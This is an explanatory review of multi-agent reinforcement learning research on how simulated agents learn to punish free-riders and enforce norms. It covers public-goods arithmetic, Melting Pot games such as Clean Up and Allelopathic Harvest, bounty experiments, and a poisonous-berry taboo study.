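# Learned punishment and norm classifiers in multi-agent reinforcement learning

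## Social dilemmas, punishment and the games used to study them

Researchers study learned punishment in multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which several simulated agents share a world and each improves its behaviour by trial and error. In some of these worlds, one agent can make another worse off, usually by hitting it with a short-range beam. The agents aren't told whom to hit, so they have to learn when hitting another agent is worthwhile and what provokes others to hit them. Researchers use these simulations to study how a group with no police or written law can come to enforce rules on its own members. The work also has an engineering motive, because self-driving cars from competing companies have to get along on the same roads, and the companies may not want to show each other what they trained their cars to do.

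Some designs add a norm classifier, a model that labels behaviour as approved or disapproved by the group. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) introduced one, the Classifier Norm Model (CNM), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. Each agent trains its own classifier on a public record of who punished whom, and gets extra reward for punishing in line with it. The games in which the agents learn, and what counts as punishment in those games, considerably affect how long the resulting rules last, whether they survive when agents are grouped with different partners, and whether somebody could abuse them.

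### Agents that learn, and the games they play

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that repeatedly receives an observation, picks an action and gets back a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns its observations so far into a probability for each possible action. In the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network, each observation is a small image, and the agent acts almost at random at the start of training. Over many millions of steps, a learning algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that brought more reward than expected more likely.

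The algorithm maximises a discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is a number a little below 1. Vinitsky and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its value, and a reward 500 steps away for less than 1 percent. This matters for cooperation because shared work tends to lower rewards now and raise them much later.

A Markov game puts several such agents into one world. Each player sees only part of the world's current state, and all players choose their actions at the same time. The joint action (a₁, …, a_N) determines, with an element of chance, the next state and a separate reward for each player. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and actions. The games below are also "general-sum", meaning that one player's gain need not be another's loss, so all players can do well or badly together.

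An agent "prefers" eating to working only in the sense that eating brings it more discounted reward, so training pushes its policy toward eating.

Learning is harder when several agents learn together, because each agent's environment includes the others, and they keep changing. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) gave each agent a standard single-agent algorithm and noted that the presence of other learners breaks the assumption the algorithm relies on. Behaviour that once earned high rewards can stop working after the other agents learn to respond to it. Likewise, whether an agent benefits from punishing free-riders depends on whether the free-riders have learned to react to punishment.

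### A dilemma in numbers

Five players each have one unit, which they can keep or put into a common pot. A referee triples the pot and divides it equally among all five, whether they contributed or not. Each contributed unit becomes three, so every player gets 0.6 from it. The contributor is therefore 0.4 worse off than if it had kept the unit, whatever the others do, and the other four gain 2.4 between them.

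If all five players contribute, the referee distributes 15 units and each player ends with 3, a gain of 2. If nobody contributes, nobody gains. But a player who keeps its unit while the other four contribute ends with 3.4. This is a social dilemma because each player gains by defecting, yet all do better if all cooperate. The free-rider problem is the part of the dilemma that arises once cooperation is under way, when each agent would rather leave the shared work to others already doing it.

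If players can fine one another, a total fine above 0.4 for keeping a unit makes contributing more profitable. With a fine of 0.5, a player who keeps its unit while the others contribute ends with 2.9, compared with 3 if it had contributed. The fine can also be split among players, with four each imposing 0.125.

Punishment solves the dilemma, provided that somebody punishes. Suppose that imposing the fine of 0.5 costs the punisher 0.2. In a single round the punisher simply loses 0.2, because the free-rider has already kept its unit. Over many rounds the punisher gets a return, because a free-rider who starts contributing adds 0.6 per round to the payoff of each of the other four players. But the three who didn't punish gain the same 0.6, so each player does best if another one punishes. If keeping the free-rider contributing instead costs 1 per round, no player will do it alone, even though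 the four together would gain 2.4. This is the second-order free-rider problem, in which everyone gains when defectors are punished but each agent prefers that someone else bear the cost.

Adding a threshold to the game creates another obstacle. Suppose the referee pays out only if the pot holds at least three units, and otherwise destroys it. If only one or two players contribute, each loses its whole unit. A third contributor brings the pot to the threshold and ends with 1.8 units instead of 1. A fourth faces the original dilemma again, because contributing leaves it 0.4 units worse off. Now suppose there are two pots, each with its own threshold of three. If four players contribute but split evenly between the pots, neither pot reaches its threshold and all four lose their units.

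The start-up problem covers both of these problems, because no agent wants to begin the shared work, or to pick one way of doing it, before enough others have joined. Vinitsky and colleagues take the terms "start-up" and "free-rider" from Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver's 1993 book on collective action, and link each to a motive. Early in learning, an agent defects out of something like fear, because so few others are working that its own effort wouldn't matter. Later, when most others are working, it defects out of something like greed.

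Punishment can help in both periods, but in different ways. A fine for keeping one's unit makes working more profitable than keeping it. A fine for backing the less popular pot may not affect anyone's willingness to work, but everyone can learn from it which pot to back. A group that punishes only laziness could still split its effort between two incompatible projects.

### Punishment by bystanders, and what makes a norm

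In the pot game, the free-rider harms every other player, though only by 0.6. Much human punishment comes from people who have lost nothing, such as a passer-by who tells off a litterer in somebody else's street. This is called third-party punishment, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast based an account of social order on it. In their view, a norm is a group's shared classification of actions as violations or non-violations, and it holds because members voluntarily punish violations, without needing a central authority to do so.

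*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) turns this account into a small formal model that makes its assumptions easy to see. Two group members, a victim and a bystander, meet a scofflaw, who can obey or break a rule drawn at random from the group's list. Some members are always willing to punish when they are bystanders, and others never are. Punishers bear a cost *c* in every encounter to signal their willingness beforehand. The scofflaw obeys if the bystander is a punisher and breaks the rule otherwise. The victim is always willing to punish, but this has no effect without the bystander's support. If the rule matters, the victim gains *R* from obedience and loses *R* from a violation. No one is actually punished in this model because the threat is enough to deter the scofflaw, so punishers bear the cost only to maintain that threat.

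Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the term "silly rules" for rules that do not matter to anyone's welfare. Their example comes from ethnographers who lived with the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men smoke every part of their arrows, feathers included, keep the arrows warm, and use only dark feathers. In one season they carried 402 arrows on nine foraging trips and shot nine of them. One man makes his arrows far too long and decorates them with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he does not socialise with the rest of the village. An observer could learn from the mockery that dark feathers are compulsory, but not from looking only at whether an arrow flies.

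The example also suggests that a machine might learn a norm by observing which actions draw punishment and which do not. But the formal model assumes that everyone knows the rules from the start and that punishers will punish. A reinforcement learning agent that starts from scratch has to learn to classify actions as punishable or not, and it has to acquire a reason to punish when doing so lowers its own reward and mostly benefits others. It also has to learn to comply, which is separate from learning to punish, because an agent can become very good at avoiding punishment without ever punishing others.

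### Harvests, rivers and berries

Most of the games in this research belong to Melting Pot, an open-source collection from the AI laboratory DeepMind. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced it with 21 games and about 85 tests, which place trained agents among partners they have never met. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 games and more than 250 tests. The games resemble simple video games seen from above. An agent typically sees an area of 11 by 11 cells, with nine rows ahead of it and one behind, as an image 88 pixels square. It is not given the rules, so it learns about apples, rivers and beams only from pixels and reward.

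**Commons harvest** comes from Perolat and colleagues, who adapted it from laboratory experiments with human players. Agents eat apples, which grow back faster when other apples are close by. In the Melting Pot version, an eaten apple returns with probability 0.025 per step if three or more apples remain within a radius of two cells, 0.005 if two remain, and 0.001 if one remains, which gives average waits of 40, 200 and 1,000 steps. If none remain, it never returns. A lone agent has no reason to strip a patch bare until the game is nearly over, but when others are around, it has an incentive to take the last apple before they do. Cooperating in this game therefore means leaving enough apples uneaten for the patch to regrow.

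**Clean Up** is a spatial version of the pot game. Seven players earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect in an orchard, and the apples grow only while a nearby river stays reasonably clean. Pollution builds up at a constant rate, and past a certain level the apples stop growing altogether. Players can clean the river only at close range, so a player who cleans has to leave the orchard and forgo apples in the meantime. The apples that grow as a result go to whoever is in the orchard.

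**Allelopathic Harvest** is the more complex of the two games in which Vinitsky and colleagues tested their design. (In botany, "allelopathic" plants suppress their neighbours.) Sixteen agents live in a field of red, green and blue berry plants. The larger a colour's share of the field, the faster its berries ripen. Agents can replant unripe berries in any colour and eat ripe ones. Eight agents get 2 points for eating a red berry and 1 for any other; the other eight get 2 for green and 1 for any other.

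Agapiou and colleagues give exact numbers, and they repay a little arithmetic. The field has 348 plants, 116 of each colour at the start, and on each step an unripe berry ripens with a probability of 0.000005 times the number of plants of its colour. When the colours are evenly mixed, the whole field can produce about 0.2 ripe berries per step. A field in one colour can produce about 0.6, three times as many. The CNM version halves the growth constant, which leaves the factor of three as it was. Take as one unit the berries that an agent would get from its equal share of the mixed field, suppose that it eats whatever comes its way, and ignore the time spent planting. Its reward then works out like this:

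| Field | Agents that favour red | Agents that favour green |
|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| All red | 6 | 3 |
| All green | 3 | 6 |
| All blue | 3 | 3 |

Everyone does better with any single colour, even blue, than with a mix. But the two camps prefer different colours, and a group that drifts into blue would lose much by leaving it, even though blue is neither camp's favourite.

The same numbers show that replanting is hard to start. In the evenly mixed field, the first agent to replant a berry raises the growth of the whole field by about 0.005 percent. Once 300 of the 348 plants share a colour and the other 48 are split evenly between the remaining two colours, one more replanting adds about 0.6 percent, over a hundred times as much. Even then, the planter gets on average only a sixteenth of the added growth and would collect nearly as much by eating while the others plant.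 Discounting also nearly eliminates any benefit that arrives hundreds of steps later, so it is not surprising if an agent learning from reward alone only eats.

**Clean Up with Startup Problem** does something similar to Clean Up. The river now carries two types of pollution, and as Vinitsky and colleagues describe it, apples grow faster the more lopsided the balance between the types. If the agents clean both equally, they get no apples. So they have to settle on one type as well as find enough cleaners. An apple is worth 1 to every agent whichever type the group picks, so there are no rival tastes of the berry kind to argue over. (The growth formula in the appendix of the 2021 preprint does not fit this description, since it gives almost the same growth at any level of pollution. It is presumably a misprint.)

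Both CNM games make norms much easier to enforce by colouring each agent according to its latest work. An agent turns red after planting a red berry or cleaning red pollution, and it can turn grey when it eats. A passing agent can therefore see who has been working, on what, and who has only been eating. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to chocolate all over a child's face, which reveals the theft of a cookie even if nobody saw it.

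Eating turns an agent grey only some of the time, and the rule depends on the game. In Allelopathic Harvest, eating a berry turns an agent grey with a probability of one minus the share of the most common colour, which is two in three at the start and one in ten once a single colour covers 90 percent of the field. Vinitsky and colleagues added this rule because agents in a nearly uniform field had little left to replant, so they turned grey and could be mistaken for free-riders. The agents had learned to recolour berries quickly just to avoid looking like free-riders. In Clean Up with Startup Problem, an agent can eat 20 apples in a row and turns grey at the 21st if it has not cleaned in between. An agent's colour is therefore a fairly good indication of what it has done recently, but not a measure of how much work it does.

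### What a zap is, and what it is not

Agents in all these games punish each other with a beam, and researchers call a hit a zap. The effect of a zap varies by game. In the original commons harvest, it removes the target for 25 steps and doesn't directly change either agent's score. In Melting Pot's Clean Up, it removes the target for 50 steps.

The two CNM games use a graduated version. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and leaves a visible mark. If another hit lands while the mark is there, the target loses 10 points and disappears from the game for 25 steps. The mark fades after 50 steps without a hit. (Raphael Köster and colleagues used a similar mark in a later-published experiment about a poisonous berry.) Ten points is a heavy loss, equal to ten apples or five berries of an agent's favourite colour. The agent that fires loses no points. It gives up one step, because it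 cannot fire and move at once, plus any time it needs to get within three cells of its target.

Punishing takes less from the punisher here than in the pot game, where it gave up 0.2 to inflict a loss of 0.5. The second-order problem remains, because an agent loses eating time while it aims and receives only a sixteenth of the small benefit from making a neighbour slightly more industrious. In the human experiments that inspired the game, a participant could pay a fee to have points deducted from someone else. Perolat and colleagues deliberately chose a beam that takes effect inside the game, through lost time and missed apples, because they argued that this is more realistic than one that acts only on the scores.

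When a beam has effects inside the game, an agent can have reasons to use it that are unrelated to anyone's conduct, since a rival that is frozen or removed cannot eat. Agapiou and colleagues state that agents in Allelopathic Harvest could use the beam to punish or to compete over berries, and Vinitsky and colleagues say the same of both their games. The agent takes the same action in either case, and nothing labels that action as a sign of disapproval. In Melting Pot's Allelopathic Harvest, it is one of ten actions, alongside six for moving and turning and three for planting.

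Competition alone can produce a lot of zapping and can even improve harvests. Agents in Perolat and colleagues' commons game at first stopped using the beam because it didn't help them. They then became so efficient at harvesting that they stripped the map, and in the resulting scarcity they learned that zapping a rival out of the game left more apples for them. Over time they began zapping even when apples were more plentiful. The harvest recovered to slightly above its earlier peak, because enough agents were out of the game at any given moment for the apples to grow back. In a variant where only one of the twelve agents had the beam, that agent took over a territory, kept the others out and ate more than they did. None of this involves a rule that an agent could break, so more zapping and better harvests don't show that a group has a norm.

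Vinitsky and colleagues compare the zap to a car horn, which drivers use both to rebuke each other and to warn of danger. People can usually tell from context which is meant. In the CNM, a sanctioning opportunity arises whenever one agent is in a position to zap another. The model records a zap as disapproval and no zap as approval, whatever the agent's motive. The classifiers therefore learn from a zap made to get food as if it expressed disapproval. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge this when they suggest that the early pattern might be as simple as zapping whoever competes for a visible berry.

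To distinguish enforcement from competition, researchers have to compare how often agents fire at those that planted the wrong colour, or nothing, with how often they fire at those that planted the right one. An agent planting blue in a mostly red field is no more of a competitor for food than its red neighbours, so if it draws more fire, that is fairly good evidence of a norm about colours. Attacks on grey agents are harder to interpret because those agents have just eaten and are probably near food. An agent that fires at them may be punishing them for not planting, or may only be removing competitors for the food.

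## Agents that learn to punish from reward alone

The simplest way to let agents punish one another is to add a zap to their list of actions and change nothing else. The learning algorithm treats zapping like any other action, such as turning left or planting a berry. Agents trained this way rarely learn to enforce anything useful. Vinitsky and colleagues interpret earlier research as showing that learners who share no information usually cannot resolve social dilemmas unless their environment has a special feature that helps. A few studies indicate what such a feature might be and help explain why agents in environments without it tend to stop zapping or use the zap to get food.

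### Why a zap looks like a mistake

In Clean Up, an agent that happens to zap a free-rider in the orchard immediately loses a step, and maybe an apple that another player reaches first. It benefits only if the free-rider starts cleaning, the river becomes clean enough for more apples to grow, and the agent reaches some of those apples before the other six players.

Suppose an agent loses one apple by zapping, and the zap leads to extra apples 300 steps later, which the seven players share equally. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward 300 steps away counts for about 5 percent of its value, so the zap has to bring the group about 143 extra apples to make up for the agent's loss. Even then, it would be hard for the algorithm to identify the zap as the cause, because every player took hundreds of other actions in the meantime.

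The punisher's algorithm also leaves out much of the benefit of a zap, because it credits the zap only with reward from the rest of the same episode (one complete game). A free-rider's network changes gradually over many episodes, so whatever it learns from a zap will mostly show in later games. A free-rider could respond within the same game if it had already learned to head for the river after a hit, but it would have learned this only if hits had regularly followed free-riding.

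At the start of training they don't, because agents act almost at random and hit workers as often as free-riders. The pot game shows what this does to the incentive to cooperate. Contributing a unit costs a player 0.4. Let *F* be the fine, *p* the chance of a fine for keeping the unit, and *q* the chance of a fine for contributing it. Contributing pays only if

(*p* − *q*) × *F* > 0.4.

With a fine of 0.5, the two chances have to differ by more than 0.8. Random zaps make them about equal, so the left side stays near zero however large the fine is, and a heavier fine only lowers everyone's reward. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that exploratory zaps can keep hitting cooperative agents even after free-riding has declined.

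Punishing free-riders benefits an agent only after they have learned to respond to it, which they don't do until punishment has become selective. Until then, a zap usually wastes a step and occasionally gets a rival away from a ripe apple, so training may well eliminate the zap or turn it into a way of competing for food.

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) trained groups of five agents in early versions of Clean Up and commons harvest, with a beam that fined whoever it hit. Ordinary learners failed to reach a good outcome in either game. Hughes and colleagues attributed much of this failure to temporal credit assignment, the problem of connecting an action with consequences that arrive much later.

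They then gave some agents a crude form of envy. At every step, an envious agent loses

α/(*N* − 1) × Σⱼ max(*e*ⱼ − *e*ᵢ, 0),

where *N* is the number of agents, *e*ᵢ is the agent's own recent reward and *e*ⱼ is another agent's. "Recent reward" here is a running total in which older rewards gradually fade. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5, so in a group of five an agent loses 1.25 for each point by which another agent is ahead. An apple is worth only 1. Fining the agent in the lead narrows the gap immediately, so the punisher gets its return at once and doesn't have to wait for the apples to grow back.

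Making agents envious helped a great deal in the harvest game, even when only one of the five was envious. Hughes and colleagues explain that envious agents punish others at the time of the offence. They also tried delaying the envy penalty, and concluded that envy works by improving credit assignment. This is fairly good evidence that timing is a large part of the problem, at least in the harvest game. Envy did not increase cooperation in Clean Up, however, so prompt punishment evidently isn't enough when someone also has to learn to do the work. The envious agents were also no longer learning from the environment's reward alone, because they could see everyone else's recent rewards and the designers had added a penalty for being behind.

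### Zapping rivals in the commons

Perolat and colleagues did not modify the agents' reward, and their 2017 study is still one of the clearest records of how agents use a beam without being told its purpose. The study was meant to model how people use fisheries, pastures and groundwater, and it deliberately left out bargaining and persuasion. Each agent estimated the future reward of every available action and usually took the one with the highest estimate. The share of random actions fell from 100% at the start to 10%.

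Perolat and colleagues tracked four measures of the group, because individual scores can't show what is happening to it as a whole. Efficiency is the group's total reward per step. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. Sustainability is the average time within an episode at which agents collect their apples, so it falls when they eat everything early. Peace is the average number of agents not serving a time-out.

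Training in commons harvest went through three phases. During "naïvety", which lasted about 900 episodes, peace rose as the agents stopped using the beam. During "tragedy", the apples ran out about 500 steps into an episode, and at the worst point the agents collected less than half as many as they had when acting at random. "Maturity" began at around episode 1,500, when the agents first fought over scarce apples. From then on, peace fell while efficiency and sustainability rose.

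Perolat and colleagues also trained agents without the beam, and those agents used up their apples much earlier. So the beam helped preserve the commons, but it may not have done so by enforcing a norm.

Perolat and colleagues compared the average returns of agents that zapped and agents that did not, for every possible mix of the two. After 3,000 episodes, an agent earned more by zapping than by not zapping, however many of the others zapped. But the group would have collected the most if seven of its members had not zapped, so the agents zapped too much for their collective good. The second-order free-rider problem would lead to too little punishment, but these agents had no reason to leave zapping to others, because it directly earned them apples.

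The agents' defence of territory falls short of a norm in Hadfield and Weingast's sense, because the lone armed agent mentioned earlier defended its territory only for its own benefit and no bystander ever defended another agent's territory. One could still argue that the agents had invented property, since an agent that holds a territory and fires at intruders seems to enforce a rule against trespassing. The lone armed agent also harvested its territory sustainably, and Perolat and colleagues note that real lobster fishers defend territories too.

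Inequality in the agents' rewards also depended on the walls. When all agents had the beam and each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to keep others out took most of the rewards for a long time. On a map where one region grew apples faster than the rest, the other agents never caught up. Without walls, or with several entrances, learning first brought no such advantage.

The study's peace measure counts how many agents are in time-out, but not what they did beforehand, so it can't show whether an agent that ate the last apple of a patch was fired at more often than one that left it. Without that comparison, there is no evidence of a rule about harvesting, and Perolat and colleagues' explanation, that time-outs reduced the number of active agents, is enough to account for the recovery.

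### When the environment pays the punisher

Agents in the commons learned to zap because zapping gave them a benefit that agents who didn't zap missed. A private benefit like this could in principle also support real enforcement. In *Emergence of Punishment in Social Dilemma with Environmental Feedback*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2023) worked out mathematically when it would.

Their model has two very large populations. Members of one play the pot game in small groups, with new partners each time. Members of the other only watch. Each watcher oversees one player and decides in advance whether to punish that player if it defects. Punishing costs the watcher α and the defector β. The watcher also receives a payoff from the environment, which can depend on how the player behaved and on whether the watcher is a punisher. Two differences sum this up:

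- δ_C is how much more the environment pays a punisher than a non-punisher when the player cooperates.
- δ_D is the same difference when the player defects.

In each population, a strategy spreads when it earns more than the average. Let *x* be the share of players who cooperate, *y* the share of watchers who punish, and *k* the net cost of contributing, which was 0.4 in the pot game. Then

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(β*y* − *k*)

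d*y*/d*t* = *y*(1 − *y*)[δ_C *x* + (δ_D − α)(1 − *x*)].

According to the first equation, cooperation spreads when the share of punishers is above *k*/β. With a fine of 0.5 that comes to 0.8, the same threshold as before, because here a defector's chance of a fine is just the share of punishers and a cooperator's is zero. According to the second, punishing spreads when the expression in square brackets is positive. What happens in the long run depends mostly on two signs:

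| δ_C | δ_D − α | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | All players cooperate and all watchers punish |
| Zero | Positive | All players cooperate; the share of punishers settles above *k*/β |
| Positive | Negative | Either full cooperation with full punishment or neither, depending on the start |
| Negative | Positive | Cooperation and punishment rise and fall in endless cycles |
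| Negative | Negative | Cooperation and punishment both die out |

In the third row, punishment itself has trouble getting started. If δ_C is 0.2 and δ_D − α is −0.2, punishing spreads only while more than half of the players cooperate, so it may never spread in a group that starts out mostly defecting. The cycles in the fourth row arise because punishing is a disadvantage among cooperators. Punishers reduce defection and then become rarer, defection returns, and punishing becomes an advantage again.

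Wang and colleagues show what private return would solve the second-order free-rider problem, but they assume that such a return exists and don't explain where it comes from. A clean river feeds everyone in the orchard, including agents who never punished anybody. If that is the only benefit, δ_C and δ_D are both zero, and punishers do worse than non-punishers whenever anyone defects, so the problem remains.

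Wang and colleagues also rule out mistaken punishment, since a watcher in their model can't fine a cooperator. In commons harvest, by contrast, an agent gains from removing any neighbour, greedy or restrained. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that punishing cooperators could undermine their result, and they leave that problem for later work. Strategies in their model spread according to payoff, but no individual agent has to learn from experience whom to punish.

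### A bounty on defectors

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, used individual learners that could punish the wrong target. The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which defecting always gives a player a higher reward, although both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each population had five agents and trained for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each. The researchers repeated every experiment twenty times.

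After each round, agents could punish the players. Under direct punishment, each of the two players decided whether to punish the other. Under third-party punishment, the simulation picked two agents who had not played in that game, and each decided whether to punish one player. Some populations used both. In half of the conditions, agents also chose their partner for the coming episode based on public reputation scores, and the chosen agent could not refuse. In the other half, the simulation paired them at random.

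An agent's reputation rose by 1 for cooperating and by 2 for punishing a defector. It fell by 1 for defecting and by 3 for punishing a cooperator. Each agent had separate networks for choosing partners, playing and punishing, and the punishing network received both players' latest actions as input.

An agent that punished another lost 10 units, and its target lost 3. If the target was a defector, the punisher also received a bounty. Dasgupta and Musolesi tested a bounty of 7 units, which left the punisher with a net loss of 3, and one of 12, which left it with a net gain of 2.

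With the smaller bounty, no population learned to punish and all of them ended up defecting. This happened even though rightful punishers gained reputation, which might have brought them more and better games where agents could choose partners. Biologists have proposed this benefit to explain why people punish even when they lose by it, but in these populations it was not enough to offset a loss of 3 units.

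With the larger bounty, every population learned to punish and came to cooperate. In Wang and colleagues' notation, the bounty had changed δ_D − α from −3 to +2. (The correspondence is loose, since Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents decide after seeing what the target did.) They then compared the types of punishment under the larger bounty:

| Type of punishment | Cooperation at the end | Punishment of cooperators at the end | Group's total reward | Effect of choosing partners |
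|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Lowest of the three | None | Highest | Slightly more cooperation, and steadier |
| Third-party | Higher | Some | In between | Slightly slower to reach cooperation |
| Both | Highest, and reached soonest | Some | Lowest | Slightly slower to reach cooperation |

For well over a hundred episodes at the start, populations with direct punishment mostly defected and punished a lot, often targeting cooperators. From about episode 140 they began to target defectors, and by about episode 265 those that could also choose their partners punished only defectors. Cooperation began to rise quickly at around episode 350. By episode 475, punishment had fallen to the lowest level of any condition because few defectors were left to punish. The remaining defectors then faced less risk of punishment, and in the populations that could choose partners about a tenth of behaviour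 was still defection at the end.

The payoffs help explain why so much defection was useful for learning. An agent gains 2 units for punishing a defector and loses 10 for punishing a cooperator, so one that can't yet tell them apart profits from punishing only if more than five in six of its targets are defectors. When nearly everyone defects, even inaccurate punishers earn something, and they see many examples from which to learn the difference. Populations with third-party punishment were more accurate at first and reached cooperation early. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that they then met too few defectors to finish learning, which would explain why they never entirely stopped punishing cooperators.

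The same rewards and penalties explain the ranking by total reward. Each rightful punishment lowers the group's total reward by 1 unit, since the punisher gains 2 and the target loses 3. Each wrongful punishment lowers it by 13. Populations with both types of punishment had twice as many opportunities to punish wrongly, so they earned the least even though they cooperated the most. The amount of cooperation alone is therefore a poor measure of how well a punishment system works.

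Without punishment or partner choice, agents that could see each other's reputations all ended up defecting. Defection also became dominant when Dasgupta and Musolesi fed reputations into the punishing network, which suggests that punishment works better when it responds to the target's latest action than to its past. All populations learned to pick cooperators as partners, but none came to prefer punishers in general. Only populations with direct punishment alone learned to favour agents that punished defectors.

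The ranking of direct against third-party punishment should be treated with some caution, because the type of punishment wasn't the only difference between the conditions. Populations with third-party punishment could see reputations while playing the game, unlike those with direct punishment alone. Dasgupta and Musolesi chose this design to give each condition the inputs that suited it best. The evidence for the bounty's effect is stronger, because the bounty decided the outcome in every condition. Population size seems to matter little, as groups of up to 30 agents behaved much like groups of five.

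### What it takes

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compared its own design with ordinary learners that had a punishing action. Across four games, the ordinary learners again mostly failed to use that action well. The paper also objects that it is unrealistic to assume that punishing directly rewards the punisher, which is a fair complaint about the bounty of 12.

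Two experiments with language models give conflicting results. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained on a collective reward. In a public goods game without punishment, its contributions peaked at 81 percent of what it could give, then fell to 31 percent as training continued. With a punishment stage, they stayed between 94 and 97 percent. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), adding a punishment stage slightly reduced contributions, and the agents punished high contributors more. Neither result contradicts the earlier findings, because the first model was not trained to serve its own interests and the agents in the second did not learn the game from reward. But the second shows that a punishment stage can do harm when agents punish the wrong players.

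For self-interested agents to learn to enforce cooperation, punishing must quickly benefit the punisher itself. A better-kept commons many steps later is too small and too delayed a benefit, and a good reputation was not enough in Dasgupta and Musolesi's simulation. The benefit must also depend on what the target did. In commons harvest, zapping quickly benefited the agent that did it, but the benefit came from removing anyone near the food, so agents learned to compete. With the bounty of 12, agents benefited only from punishing defectors, and they learned to enforce cooperation.

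Learners also need enough defectors to practise punishing, and defecting must draw enough extra punishment, compared with cooperating, to outweigh what a defector gains. A large bounty for punishing can create these conditions, but someone has to decide which acts it applies to. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's simulation, the experimenters decided this before training began.

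## Enforcing taboos fixed by the experimenter

Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents learned to punish defectors when the bounty was large enough, but punishing took them a single decision. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offered a bounty too, but their agents had to find, chase and hit offenders. The offenders had to work out which of their actions had led to the hit. The researchers fixed the rules in advance so they could study how agents learn to enforce and obey a rule separately from how a group settles on one. Their best-known result is that a group can do better, for a while, if it also enforces a pointless rule. An early version of the experiment appeared in 2020 as *Silly Rules Improve the Capacity of Agents to Learn Stable Enforcement*.

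### A poisonous berry

Twelve agents with separate neural networks learn together, and eight of them, chosen at random, take part in each 1,000-step episode. The world is 33 by 12 cells, and berries of 24 colours grow in it. Eating any berry earns an agent 4 points, but pink berries are poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent eats one, each further berry earns it only 1 point. Only their colour distinguishes poisonous berries from the others, and agents cannot see whether they or anyone else has been poisoned.

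Berries grow back so readily that the agents hardly compete for them. Zapping a neighbour therefore doesn't get an agent more food, which is the motive for most of the zapping in commons harvest. The lack of competition also means the game is not a social dilemma. An agent that eats the poisonous berry harms only itself, so a taboo on that berry helps the group by keeping its members from making a mistake.

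In principle, an agent could learn to avoid the poison without help. If it eats one berry every ten steps, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, being poisoned lowers its discounted return by about 11 points, nearly three times the reward for the pink berry. But it eats about ten other berries before the poison takes effect, and any of them could appear to be the cause. The algorithm also learned from stretches of 100 steps at a time, so a pink berry and the first reduced reward never fell within the same stretch. Under the published rules, a second pink berry does no further harm, so the agent makes only one informative mistake per episode.

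In two of the three conditions, some berries are taboo. When an agent eats one, the environment marks the agent by changing its colour in the other agents' view. The agent doesn't see its own mark. Köster and colleagues explain in an April 2021 manuscript, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, that seeing the mark would make it trivial for the agent to identify the forbidden berry. Other agents can earn a bounty by hitting a marked agent, and the hit removes the mark.

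| Condition | Poisonous berry | One particular harmless berry | Populations trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | Allowed | Allowed | 5 |
| Important rule | Taboo | Allowed | 15 |
| Silly rule | Taboo | Taboo | 15 |

Köster and colleagues compare the berry game, where the environment classifies acts and leaves enforcement to the agents, to medieval Iceland. An official called the law speaker could publicly label an act unlawful, but Iceland had no public enforcers. Ordinary citizens had to shun an outlaw and could take his property without consequences.

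### What a zap earns and costs

With each hit, the punisher loses 20 points and the target loses 35. If the target was marked, the punisher also receives the 35 points that the target lost.

| Target | Punisher | Target's loss | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |

Let *m* be the share of an agent's hits that land on marked agents. Zapping pays only if

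15*m* − 20(1 − *m*) > 0,

which means that *m* must be above 4/7, or about 57 percent. The true threshold is a little higher, because an agent that is chasing and aiming isn't eating. Even so, it's a more lenient standard than in Dasgupta and Musolesi's simulation, where more than five in six targets had to be defectors.

Obeying the taboo can be worthwhile even when punishers miss most violations. A taboo berry is worth at most 4 points, and a hit takes away 35. Let *p* be the chance of a hit for eating a taboo berry and *q* the chance for eating any other berry. By the same reasoning as in the pot game, avoiding taboo berries is worthwhile once (*p* − *q*) × 35 is above 4. The two chances therefore have to differ by only about 0.11, compared with 0.8 in the pot game.

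Even a correct zap loses the group 20 points, the value of five healthy berries. The group recovers these points if the zap stops an agent from poisoning itself while that agent still has at least seven berries to eat, because poisoning would reduce the value of each berry by 3 points. When agents punish someone for eating the harmless taboo berry, the group never recovers the 20 points directly, and it also loses any time its members spend avoiding good food.

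### Enforcement comes before compliance

Agents without rules never learned to avoid the poison, and the time they spent poisoned didn't fall during training. In both conditions with a taboo, agents quickly came to spend less time poisoned than agents without rules. After the initial learning, the groups with taboos also earned more total reward than those without, even after subtracting all the reward lost to punishment.

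The agents first learned to stop hitting unmarked agents, and they learned this fastest in the condition without rules, where hits never earned a reward. Hits on marked agents then rose steeply as agents became better at catching them. Agents began to eat fewer taboo berries only after that, and hits on marked agents declined at the same time because there were fewer marked agents to hit.

Agents also spent less and less time marked, but this alone doesn't show that they had learned to obey. Punishment removes the mark, so time spent marked would fall if agents punished each other faster, even if they broke the taboo as often as before. The number of taboo berries eaten is the better measure of compliance.

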